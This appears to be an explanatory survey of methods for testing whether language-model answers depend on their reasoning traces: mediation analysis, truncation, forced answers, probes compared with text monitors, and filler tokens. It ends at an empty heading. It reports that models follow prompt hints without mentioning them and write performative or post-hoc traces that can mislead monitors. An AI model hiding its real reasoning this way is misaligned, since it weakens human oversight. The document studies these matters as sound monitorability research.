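# Measuring what reasoning traces carry: resampling and causal intervention

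## Reasoning traces and what it means for an answer to depend on one

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between receiving a prompt and giving its final answer. It began as a prompting technique around 2022, when researchers found that models solved more problems if the prompt asked for working before the answer. Developers have since trained reasoning models to write a long trace whether or not the prompt asks for one. A trace usually looks like a person's working, with intermediate results, second thoughts and corrections. AI developers also use traces for oversight, by having a human or automated monitor check them for signs that a model is about to do something harmful.

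Reading a trace does not show whether the answer depends on it, because the model might have reached its answer without using the text. Better scores with a trace do not show this either. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) points out that the gain may come from the text, from the extra computation that comes with more text, or from internal states that the text helps to organise. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to change something and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by cutting traces short and altering them, and many later experiments build on theirs.

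### How a model produces a trace and an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The trace comes out this way and so does the answer; the mechanism is the same on both sides of the boundary. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as

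S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k)),

where S(0) is the user's prompt, S(k) is the text after k steps, M is the model and ⊕ means "append".

Within one run, the tokens pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token position, using the activations from the layer below. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so the activations at the last position can depend on all the text before it. The model uses these last-position activations to compute the probabilities for the next token. The weights, which are numbers set during training, determine how every step is calculated and stay the same while the model answers.

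Every experiment that edits a trace relies on the fact that, with the weights fixed, the text so far determines the probability of everything that can follow. In practice, the software caches some of the activations from earlier positions so that it doesn't have to redo the whole calculation for each new token. But the model computed those activations from the earlier tokens, and as Levy and colleagues note, running the model again on the same text would reproduce everything in the cache. So if an experimenter deletes a sentence from a trace and runs the model afresh on what remains, the possible continuations have the same probabilities as if the model had written the shorter trace itself.

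Levy and colleagues compare this to a person working alone on a problem at a whiteboard, who loses all memory every ten seconds and can write one word in each interval. The person can carry over only what is on the board. A model, however, can compute things about the prompt at each position that no token states, and later positions can use the results through attention. The text determines these computations but doesn't express them, so an answer can rely on them and bypass the trace that comes just before it.

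OpenAI's Astra model passes tokens several times through the same block of layers before it outputs anything, according to Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*. This looping adds unwritten computation to each token, but the result is still a function of the text so far, so edits to the text can be interpreted the same way as in a model without looping. If a system passed lists of numbers rather than tokens from one step to the next, editing the visible text would leave part of the state unchanged. Researchers have built such systems, but Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, knew of no confirmed case in a frontier model.

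Because the software draws each token at random, the same prompt gives different traces on different runs, and sometimes different answers. One early word can lead the model to use a different method. A single trace is one draw from a distribution of possible traces, and Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that studying one draw can't establish what caused an answer. Experimenters take many draws instead. Lanham and colleagues sampled 100 traces for each question, and Macar and colleagues generated 100 rollouts for each sentence they studied. A rollout is one sampled continuation from a given text to a final answer. Resampling means keeping the trace up to a chosen point and generating many new rollouts from there. A forced answer is what the model gives when the experimenter cuts the trace off and makes the model answer immediately.

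### Two paths from prompt to answer

The prompt can affect the answer in two ways. It shapes the trace, which shapes the answer, and it can also act directly, because it remains in the model's context while the model writes the answer. Statisticians call a variable in the trace's position a mediator, and they call the passing of a cause's effect through it mediation. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applied this framework to language models, using the definitions of direct and indirect effects from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, originally 2001).

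An experimenter adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a statement that a professor favours option B. Models often follow such hints without mentioning them in their traces. The experimenter collects traces that the model wrote with and without the hint in the prompt, pairs each kind of trace with each kind of prompt, and counts how often the model answers B.

| | Unhinted trace | Hinted trace |
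|---|---|---|
| **Prompt without the hint** | 10% | 34% |
| **Prompt with the hint** | 14% | 40% |

The total effect of the hint is 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points. To get the direct effect, add the hint to the prompt but keep the trace as it would have been without one: 14 − 10 = 4 points. To get the mediated effect, also known as the indirect effect, leave the hint out and swap in the hinted trace: 34 − 10 = 24 points. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, write the same two quantities as

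direct = E[p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)]
mediated = E[p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)],

where x and x_h are the prompts without and with the hint, c and c_h are the traces that go with them, p is the probability of the hinted answer and E is the average over questions.

The direct effect of 4 points and the mediated effect of 24 add up to 28, which is 2 short of the total effect of 30. The missing 2 points are the interaction (40 − 14 − 34 + 10 = 2), meaning that the hint and the hinted trace have a slightly larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) explains that an analyst can include these points in either effect by changing the order of the steps. Adding the hint first and then swapping the trace gives a direct effect of 4 and a mediated effect of 26, so the trace carries 87% of the hint's effect. Swapping the trace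 first gives a mediated effect of 24 and a direct effect of 6, so the trace carries 80%. A claim about the share that goes through the trace therefore means little until the order is known.

The interaction is negligible in this example, but it can account for the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an illustration from Pearl and Mackenzie of a drug that activates a protein and then attacks a disease jointly with it. Neither the drug nor the active protein works alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero while the total effect is large. The same could happen with a trace that ends "I'll go with the suggestion above." That sentence leads to B when the hint is in the prompt, but refers to nothing when it isn't. An experimenter who moved the trace to a prompt with no hint would therefore measure no mediated effect, even though the trace had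 helped produce the original answer. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, give a medical parallel in which damage leads to disease only while the risk factor that caused it is still present.

Direct and indirect effects can also cancel, so a small total effect can hide two strong opposing ones. Pearl cites a contraceptive pill that is suspected of causing blood clots directly but also prevents pregnancies, which make clots more likely.

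Language models suit this kind of analysis unusually well because an experimenter can fill in the off-diagonal cells of the table by copying the trace into the other prompt and running the model again. With patients, those cells mostly cannot be observed, because they require knowing how a person would have behaved under a treatment they did not get. Pearl spends much of the paper on the assumptions needed to work around this.

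The remaining source of error is sampling. With 100 independent rollouts per cell, the standard error on the difference between 10% and 14% is about 4.6 points, so the direct effect in the example would be indistinguishable from zero, while the 24-point mediated effect would be easy to detect. However, 100 rollouts from a single hinted trace measure only the effect of that trace. The definitions average over the traces the model might have written, so an estimate needs many traces as well as many rollouts.

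### Load-bearing, faithful, legible

Most tests in this field don't need a hint. Researchers keep the prompt fixed, alter the trace, and check whether the answer changes. A step is load-bearing if altering it changes the final answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) use "load-bearing" to describe how tightly the tokens of a trace constrain what comes next. They distinguish this from faithfulness, which is how accurately a trace represents the process that produced the answer. Legibility is a separate property that describes whether a person can follow the text.

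An answer can depend on a trace that is still a poor account of the process. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on all the earlier ones, by appending each new term to a list. The list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 leads to 42, and changing the 5 would change every later term, so the program's output depends on the entries. But the list does not contain the rule that produced it, and some other rule could have produced the same list. If the program instead added ten to every term it wrote and subtracted ten before each calculation, the list would become 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. The program would work equally well, but anyone who took the written numbers at face value would be wrong about every term.

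In the reverse case, the trace is readable but the answer doesn't depend on it. If a model writes three sentences about French geography before naming the capital of France, it will still answer Paris when those sentences are deleted. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) reports similar cases, in which models wrote plausible traces but their answers barely relied on the network's activations at the trace's tokens. Such a trace can still be true. "I remember that the capital is Paris" may be a fair description of what happened. Lanham and colleagues allow that reasoning produced after the conclusion is settled can be faithful, but they see no strong reason to expect it.

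Legibility is distinct from both. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores it from 0 to 4 and separately scores coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A trace in a language the user does not know can get 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage, while a muddled trace in plain English can score well on legibility and explain nothing. Logical validity is also distinct. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examines whether a trace is a valid derivation of the correct answer that follows it, which a trace could be without the model having used it.

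Faithfulness is by far the hardest of these to establish. Unlike a test of dependence, which compares answers with other answers, a test of faithfulness has to compare the trace with the computation inside the network. Emmons and colleagues set faithfulness aside because nobody can yet interpret that computation well enough. Researchers also disagree about what should count as a failure. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since any short text has to compress a very large calculation.

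Even if an answer depends on its trace, the trace may still mislead readers. Davies and Bearman list three ways for a trace to be unfaithful. The model may have settled on its answer beforehand and written the trace as a justification. It may need to generate the trace because the accompanying computation produces the answer, even though the words fail to describe that computation. Or the useful information may be in word choice and ordering, where a reader will not notice it. Removing the trace should leave the answer intact only in the first case, while in the other two it harms the answer.

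### Necessary steps, sufficient steps and overdetermination

A step is necessary if the answer changes when the step is removed. It is sufficient if including it guarantees the answer, whatever happens to the other steps. Consider a trace that works out 17 × 24 by writing 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then adding. If the model cannot get 340 without the first line, that line is necessary, but it is not sufficient because the sum also needs 68. Because the model samples its answers, both properties are matters of degree. An experimenter measures necessity by how much the probability of 408 falls when a line is removed, and sufficiency by how much it rises when a line is inserted.

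Suppose the trace then checks the result another way, with 24 × 10 = 240 and 24 × 7 = 168, which again give 408. Each calculation now suffices and neither is necessary. Philosophers call this overdetermination. With invented numbers again, say the model answers 408 on 20% of runs with neither calculation in the trace, 95% with either one alone, and 97% with both. Deleting one calculation from the full trace costs 2 points. Adding the same calculation to an empty trace gains 75. An experimenter who deletes the calculations one at a time would conclude that neither matters, and would be badly wrong about the pair. (The interaction here is 97 − 95 − 95 + 20 = −73, so it swamps the effects it is supposed to correct.)

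Overdetermination is probably common in real traces. Models check and restate their results, and they may write a deleted idea back in a few sentences later, as Macar and colleagues found. One of the sufficient routes may also be missing from the text. Jia and Mu cite work by Dutta and colleagues from 2024 in which models solved a problem through an internal shortcut while also following the written steps, with the two routes converging in the later layers. Cutting the trace in such a case leaves the shortcut intact. The most capable models can now do more without a trace than before. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement of September 2026 that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete with no trace "is greatly expanded". A null result from deleting a step therefore shows only that the model could do without the step under those conditions, and the step may still have played a part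 in the original run.

### Kinds of edit, and a measure of their effect

The effect of an edit depends on the replacement text as well as the text it replaces. Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text itself at that point. Experimenters usually make one by resampling from just before the sentence until the model produces something with the meaning they want. An off-policy edit uses text from elsewhere, such as a handwritten sentence or one from another model's trace. The concern is that off-policy edits put the model in a position it would rarely reach unaided. It may ignore or correct the inserted sentence, and the experimenter then learns how the model handles foreign text rather than what its own sentence did.

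Experimenters sometimes want to know how a model responds to text it did not write. Jia and Mu point out that models in use already continue from such text, including tool outputs, retrieved documents and the traces of other agents. An off-policy edit reasonably approximates those conditions, but it gives weaker evidence about whether an answer depended on a sentence the model wrote itself.

After an edit the experimenter has two sets of answers to compare, one from before and one from after. With a single answer of interest, a difference in percentage points is enough. With several possible answers, many experiments use the KL divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For distributions P and Q over possible answers a,

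D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) ).

If we count only whether the model answers B in the hint example, a rise from 10% to 40% gives a divergence of 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9), or about 0.31, and a rise from 10% to 14% gives about 0.008. The first shift is seven and a half times as large in percentage points, but its divergence is nearly forty times as large, so small values need careful reading. The divergence also depends on the order of P and Q, and swapping them in the 10%-to-40% case lowers it to about 0.23. If an answer appears in the rollouts for P but never in those for Q, the formula gives infinity unless the analyst first adjusts the counts.

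Macar and colleagues build their measure of counterfactual importance on this quantity. The measure is the divergence between the answers that follow when a sentence stays in the trace and those that follow when resampling replaces it with one that has a different meaning. The divergence has no sign, so it shows that the answers changed but not which answer became more likely. For a yes-or-no decision about whether to interview a job candidate, they instead used the difference in the rate of "yes".

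## Cutting the trace short and forcing an answer

The simplest way to edit a trace is to delete the end of it. An experimenter lets the model write a full trace and an answer, then splits the trace into steps, usually sentences or paragraphs. The experimenter keeps the first i steps, deletes the rest, and adds an end-of-reasoning marker and the opening words of an answer, which the model then completes. Repeating this for every i from 0 (no trace) to n (the whole trace) gives a series of forced answers A(0), A(1), ..., A(n) to compare with the model's original answer. If a trace has ten steps and the forced answers match the original from A(2) onwards, the model could have reached that answer without writing the last eight steps.

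The opening words of the answer are meant to stop further reasoning. For mathematics problems, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used "Therefore, the final answer is" followed by an open box. With multiple-choice questions, the experimenter can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that without the opening words, when the trace ended very early, the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B kept reasoning in the answer part of its output, so the cut had not removed the reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave only an answer.

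### Early answering in 2023

Lanham and colleagues called this test early answering. They ran it on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model with eight multiple-choice tasks, ranging from school science to algebra and formal logic. The traces averaged four sentences, which is very short by current standards.

For each task, they plotted the percentage of forced answers that matched the original against the fraction of the trace that remained, then calculated the area over the curve. This area is roughly the share of forced answers that differ from the original, averaged over all the cutting points. It was 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and 0.26 on LogiQA, a logic test. The other six tasks scored between 0.02 and 0.12, and ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, scored lowest. Having a trace changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA and fewer than 10% on the three lowest-scoring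 tasks.

The result on ARC Easy makes sense because the model got 96% of the questions right with or without a trace. But the area did not generally track how much the trace improved accuracy. On LogiQA, traces improved accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the area was the second largest of the eight. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task, traces lowered accuracy by almost five points, yet the area was the same as on MMLU, a broad exam-style test where they raised it by almost four. The area measures only how much the answers depend on the trace, and a trace can change many answers without improving accuracy, because it can turn right answers into wrong ones as well as the reverse.

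Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, giving each model either an empty trace or the full one. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer between the two conditions more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. They concluded that larger models tend to produce less faithful reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) disputes this. Models that do no better than chance often favour a particular answer position, so their answers can stay the same for reasons unrelated to the trace. After correcting for this bias, the paper found a strong linear correlation between the apparent unfaithfulness of a model's traces and its accuracy on the task.

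*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) found a similar problem when it compared several automatic measures with annotations of which traces were unfaithful. Whether the final answer was wrong predicted the annotations better than how much the answer changed across prefixes. Among traces with wrong answers, none of the automatic measures did detectably better than chance. An answer that stays the same when the trace is cut short is therefore good evidence that the model didn't need the rest of the trace, but poor evidence that the trace misdescribes anything.

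How a model produces its reasoning also affects the result. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, calculated a similar area on a scale of 0 to 100. Ordinary traces scored 10.8. When the model split the question into subquestions and answered each in a separate context, the score rose to 20.5, while accuracy fell from 86.0% to 81.8%.

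### Where the forced answer settles

Reasoning models write much longer traces, so there is more to cut. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence in several Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B. Depending on the model, the forced answer never changed between the empty trace and the full one on 87% to 99% of questions about which software tool to use, 50% to 68% of multiple-choice questions, and only 8% to 31% of mathematics problems with numerical answers. Averaged over tasks, the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, changed its answer on 32% of questions and wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change.

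The surplus remained on three harder benchmarks, including graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics from 2026, where between 32% and 67% of the tokens came after the answer last changed. Results in forecasting are similar. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that a forecasting model's answer without a trace matched its most common answer with a trace on 67% of questions, and that reasoning added only 1.9 percentage points on the questions most like its training data.

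But these figures use hindsight, because the last change can be identified only once the trace is finished. Many changes in the forced answer are also brief. On the mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting switched answers 13 times per trace on average. When Datta and colleagues ignored switches that did not persist for several sentences, the average fell to 2.4.

Researchers also disagree about which point in the series counts as the moment the model settles on an answer. Suppose a model writes eight sentences and correctly answers D. The numbers below are invented.

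| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forced answer** | B | D | B | B | D | D | D | D | D |
| **Probability of D** | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

*Drop the Act* (2026) uses the first prefix that yields the correct answer. In this example that is sentence 1, and everything afterwards counts as performative, meaning that the model writes as if it were still working the answer out. Datta and colleagues use the last switch, which puts the settling point at sentence 4 and makes half the trace surplus. A rule based on the largest rise in probability would choose sentence 6 and make only a quarter surplus. The *Drop the Act* rule counts the most text as surplus because a lucky early guess is enough to meet it. The paper describes this as a measure of timing, separate from whether the written steps caused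 the model's computation.

### Forced answers, probes and a text monitor

A forced answer can show that the model is able to answer early, but not whether a person reading the trace could tell. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its trace. They tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B on a cleaned-up version of MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

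The researchers used three methods. The first was forced answering. The second was a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. Their probe could combine activations from many positions in the trace, and it predicted R1's final answer on MMLU with 88% accuracy, averaged over all cutting points. A simpler probe that saw one position at a time reached 32%. When the researchers trained a probe of the more accurate design on random labels, it reached only 28%, which suggests that the original probe was reading information already in the activations rather than solving the questions itself. The third method was a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the partial text. The researchers instructed it not to solve the question, and to return "N/A" unless the wording showed which answer the model was leaning toward.

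On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, while the monitor reached similar accuracy much later. On one question about the term "New World Order", the probe predicted R1's eventual answer with over 90% confidence before the trace began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

To put a number on this, Boppana and colleagues plotted each method's accuracy against position in the trace. Their performativity rate is the difference between the slopes of two of these curves, averaged over the trace:

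rate = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|.

They calculated it with forced answers in place of the probe as well.

| | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| **R1, MMLU** | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| **R1, GPQA-Diamond** | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| **GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU** | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| **GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond** | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A rate of 0.417 means, roughly, that the monitor gained 42 percentage points more than the probe between the beginning and end of the trace. Two curves that rise together a constant distance apart would score zero, so a low rate does not show that the text reveals everything the probe can find. The rate also depends on how cautious the monitor is, and the instructions made this one very cautious. R1's result is striking even with those reservations, because its traces on the harder questions gave the monitor and the probe new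 information at nearly the same pace, which they did not do on MMLU. The contrast is much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose rate on GPQA-Diamond is about half its rate on MMLU.

Boppana and colleagues also used the probe to decide when to stop the reasoning. Stopping R1 on MMLU once the probe reached 95% confidence preserved 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold also preserved 97% of the accuracy and saved 50% of the tokens. (Their abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond.) The probe supplied the answers in these tests, so the results show that the activations contained enough information to answer. They don't show that the model would have given the same answers if it had stopped there, which forced answering tests directly.

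### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the single sentence at which the answer settles. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. After each sentence i they forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence, p(i). The commitment boundary i* is the sentence with the largest rise:

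i* = the i that maximises p(i) − p(i−1).

The main definition of p(i) is the model's confidence in whichever answer it favours at that point, but an appendix treats it as the probability of the final answer's first token. This affects the formula because, under the main definition, the largest rise could in principle be in the model's confidence in a wrong intermediate guess.

In GPT-OSS-20B, confidence was mostly near its starting or final level. The largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. So one sentence usually accounted for most of the change, although that sentence may just have been where the model combined several lines of reasoning.

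The position of the boundary varied mainly with the model family. Gemma usually reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Before the boundary, the forced answer was sometimes confident but different from the final answer. On one of the mathematics sets, GPT-OSS-20B's traces with such answers were more than twice as long as those without. Sentences began with words that suggest second thoughts, such as "wait" and "but", about as often after the boundary as before it. Boppana and colleagues had found that R1 reconsidered and backtracked about half as often per step in traces where the probe was confident throughout. These words therefore carry some information about a whole trace but are a poor guide to where its answer settled.

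Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, a term from philosophy for a by-product that has no effect on the process that produces it. To test this, they altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, by adding or subtracting between 1 and 5. In one condition they altered a share of the numbers after the boundary and kept the whole trace. In the other they altered the same share of the numbers before the boundary and deleted everything after it.

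| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, altered before the boundary | Answer unchanged, altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 61% | 95% |
| **50%** | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more under these conditions, but the comparison is uneven. A model with altered numbers before the boundary had no later text that might have corrected an error, while one with altered numbers after the boundary still had the intact working that led to its answer. A fairer test would alter the earlier numbers and leave the later text in place.

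The right-hand column is also hard to reconcile with "epiphenomenal", because 28% of answers changed when half of the later numbers were altered. AIME answers are whole numbers and traces tend to state the answer near the end, so the model may often have copied an altered version of its own conclusion. Even so, it was using the later text. "Redundant" would be a better word, because the model can do without this text but does not ignore it when it is there. In their limitations, Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the text is useless. They note that it might calibrate the model's confidence or support later turns of a conversation, and forcing an answer would not reveal either effect.

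Boppana and colleagues found that the amount of performative text depended on question difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more. The selection of questions may explain much of this disagreement. Scalena and colleagues used no recall test like MMLU, and they dropped every trace where the model was already right without reasoning, as well as every trace that raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This removed the easy questions, which are the most likely to get an early answer and which made traces on MMLU look so performative. Datta and colleagues kept such questions, and found that the share of unchanging answers differed far more between mathematics and tool selection than between models on either task. Restoring the dropped traces and measuring again would test this explanation directly.

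### Cutting at chosen steps

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations to choose where to cut, instead of cutting everywhere. At each step they estimated the probability of the correct answer with the logit lens, which runs the model's output calculation on an earlier layer's activations. They compared this with whether the trace had stated the answer yet. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the two agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches they detected, 58% were steps they call "confabulated", where the trace continued but the probability barely moved. Another 20% were large jumps in probability with no matching change in the text.

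Li and colleagues expected the jumps to mark hidden work that the model needed, so cutting the trace there would lower accuracy. To test this, they cut a trace at a jump, forced an answer, and compared the accuracy with that from cuts one or two steps away and at a random step. All the cuts were made in the same trace, so differences in difficulty between questions didn't affect the comparison.

Over 410 traces, cutting at the jumps gave accuracy 4.6 percentage points higher than cutting nearby and 16.1 points higher than cutting at random. For confabulated steps, over 2,088 traces, the gains were 2.8 and 7.8 points. The comparisons with random cuts overstate the benefit, at least for confabulated steps, because Li and colleagues chose the confabulated step at which the correct answer was most probable, so a cut there should beat a random one. The comparison with nearby cuts is fairer, and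 there the effect is small.

The effect also varied by task. Cutting the trace at a confabulated step gave higher accuracy than cutting it nearby, by 8 points on a logical deduction task and by 4.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It made no difference on a mathematics benchmark or GPQA-Diamond. On PrOntoQA, which requires chains of formal deductions, accuracy was 4.5 points lower, although that could have been chance. Like the results of Boppana and colleagues, this pattern suggests that surplus text is most common where the model can find the answer early.

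A follow-up complicates the result for jumps. In 73 traces, Li and colleagues could cut both just before and just after the same jump. Compared with nearby cuts, the earlier cut made no clear difference to accuracy (−2.7 points), while the later one raised it by 13.7 points. They take this to mean that the model could reconstruct the answer from the text before the jump and did not need the text after it. But the gap between the two cuts could equally mean that the passage containing the jump contributed something. The sample is small, and each cut was compared with its own set of neighbours, so the 16-point gap does not directly measure the passage's contribution. The experiment does show that a large jump in answer probability is not enough to identify an indispensable step.

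Li and colleagues also kept the trace at full length and replaced one confabulated step with text of the same length from another question's trace. Over 1,733 traces, accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a nearby or random step lowered accuracy by about 2 points. PrOntoQA was again the exception, with a loss of 8.8 points. They conclude that the model did not use the original steps. A weaker conclusion is safer, since replacing one step would also leave accuracy unchanged if the model used the same result from elsewhere in the trace.

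### What a sufficient prefix leaves open

If the forced answer matches the original, the prefix was sufficient for that answer under that prompt, but the deleted text may still have had a function. For example, a model might work out an answer and then check it. If the check finds no error, the answer stays the same and truncation makes the check look redundant, even though it would have changed the answer if there had been a mistake. Judging the check's value requires runs that contain mistakes, so one successful trace is not enough.

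Nor does truncation isolate a step. *LIFT* (2025) writes the truncation score for step i as

s(i) = log p(a | q, r₁, ..., rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, ..., rᵢ₋₁),

where a is the answer, q the question and r₁ to rₙ the steps. The score is the loss from removing step i together with everything after it. A large value for step 3 could be due entirely to step 9. Steps inside a sufficient prefix can be dispensable too. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that sufficient prefixes took up between 34% and 64% of the steps on average, depending on the model and the set of mathematics problems. It then sorted the steps inside each prefix into removable and non-removable ones, which cutting from the end cannot do.

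Subtracting neighbouring scores gives the change at a single step but misses effects that come later. Suppose a model writes "I'll convert this to decimal first" and does the conversion ten sentences afterwards. If the experimenter forces an answer just before or just after the plan, the model has no decimal number to work with and gives the same wrong answer both times. The plan appears to have no effect, and the whole change in score appears at the conversion, even if the plan made the conversion almost certain. Bogdan and colleagues identified this weakness after forcing 100 answers at every sentence and measuring the KL divergence between the answers before and after that sentence. Sentences that carried out calculations scored highest, but earlier sentences may already have determined that those calculations would happen. Their worked example, converting a base-16 number to binary, shows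 this problem.

Forcing an answer is also an off-policy edit, because a model rarely stops mid-argument to answer. Boppana and colleagues saw signs that this distorted the results in smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace, although the probe could still find the final answer. More reasoning should not have made the answer harder to reach, and Boppana and colleagues suggest that the models were producing a plausible answer from whatever calculation the cut had interrupted.

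*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) points to the same problem using a different method. It gave the last 1,000 or so tokens of a cut trace to a separate model, Jev, and compared its answers with the forced answers of the model that wrote the trace. With traces cut at 500 tokens, Jev was 8.4 percentage points more accurate. The advantage shrank to 3.2 points at 2,000 tokens and disappeared at 32,000. Restricting the original model to the same 1,000 tokens hardly changed its accuracy, so the shorter extract does not explain the difference. Jev may simply be better at some of the questions, but the result is also consistent with forcing leaving some of the information in a prefix unused, which would make the answer seem to settle later than it really did. The prompt can also make an answer seem to settle too early because, as Scalena and colleagues point out, it pushes a model to commit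 to an answer that it might have reconsidered.

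## Replacing the trace with filler or a paraphrase

Cutting a trace short removes what the deleted sentences stated, any information hidden in their wording, and the token positions that let the model do extra computation. If accuracy falls, any of these losses could be responsible, so some experimenters replace the trace instead of deleting it.

Researchers replace the trace with either filler or a paraphrase. Filler is text unrelated to the problem, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. A paraphrase gives the same steps in different words.

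| | Stated content | Original wording | Extra positions | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original trace** | kept | kept | kept | 90% |
| **Paraphrase** | kept | changed | roughly kept | 88% |
| **Filler** | removed | removed | kept | 45% |
| **No trace** | removed | removed | removed | 40% |

With these numbers, the wording accounts for 2 points, the stated content for 43 and the extra positions for 5. This division is approximate because a model may do more or less unwritten computation while writing sentences than it does over a row of dots, and the filler test can't distinguish these cases.

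### How a model can compute over dots

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced each trace with filler, using the same 175-billion-parameter model and eight tasks as in their truncation test. The filler was copies of a token made of a space and three periods. They varied the number of copies from zero to the length of the longest trace collected for the question. Accuracy did not rise on any task and fell slightly on some. They concluded that extra computation alone did not explain why traces helped. That conclusion holds for the model they tested, but many later models do benefit from filler.

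The model's architecture allows it to use filler tokens to work on a question. It computes activations at every position, so a row of 100 dots provides 100 extra places for this work, and the model can draw on all of them when it starts its answer. The activations at those positions vary with the question, even though the dots are always the same.

However, dots don't let a model do more steps in sequence. Each layer builds on the one below, so a model with 60 layers can do at most 60 sequential steps, no matter how many dots it has. Writing a token allows more steps because the result from the top layer becomes input to the bottom layer. Once a model has written "340", it has another 60 layers in which to use that number. Filler text is fixed in advance, so it can't carry a result back to the bottom layer.

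Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) formalize this argument in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. They show that a model using filler stays within TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, while a long enough written trace lets it solve problems outside that class. One of their examples of a problem outside TC⁰ is deciding whether a graph is connected.

They also built a task called 3SUM that suits parallel computation. The model sees a list of numbers and decides whether any three of them sum to a multiple of ten in every digit position. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27 the answer is yes, because the tens digits of the last three numbers add up to 10 and so do the units digits. A model can solve this by giving each pair of numbers its own dot and processing the pairs independently. In one layer it adds each pair, and in the next it looks for a third number that completes the sum. When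 it answers, it checks whether any dot has a match.

Pfau and colleagues trained a model with four layers and 34 million parameters on this task. On lists of 12 items, it reached 100% accuracy with dots. Without them it reached only 66%, close to guessing, despite training for five times as long. On an easier pair-matching task, the best of five runs scored 93.6% with filler, 78.7% without it and 95.1% with a written trace.

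The model had difficulty learning to use the dots. In the successful 3SUM runs, half of the training examples had written traces that listed the sums of pairs, which can be computed in parallel. With training on dots alone, accuracy on 14-item lists was about 71%, no better than without dots. When Pfau and colleagues tried written traces in which later steps depended on earlier ones, the model did not learn to use the dots in eight of nine runs. Human reasoning is usually sequential in this way, so they thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

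### Filler without special training

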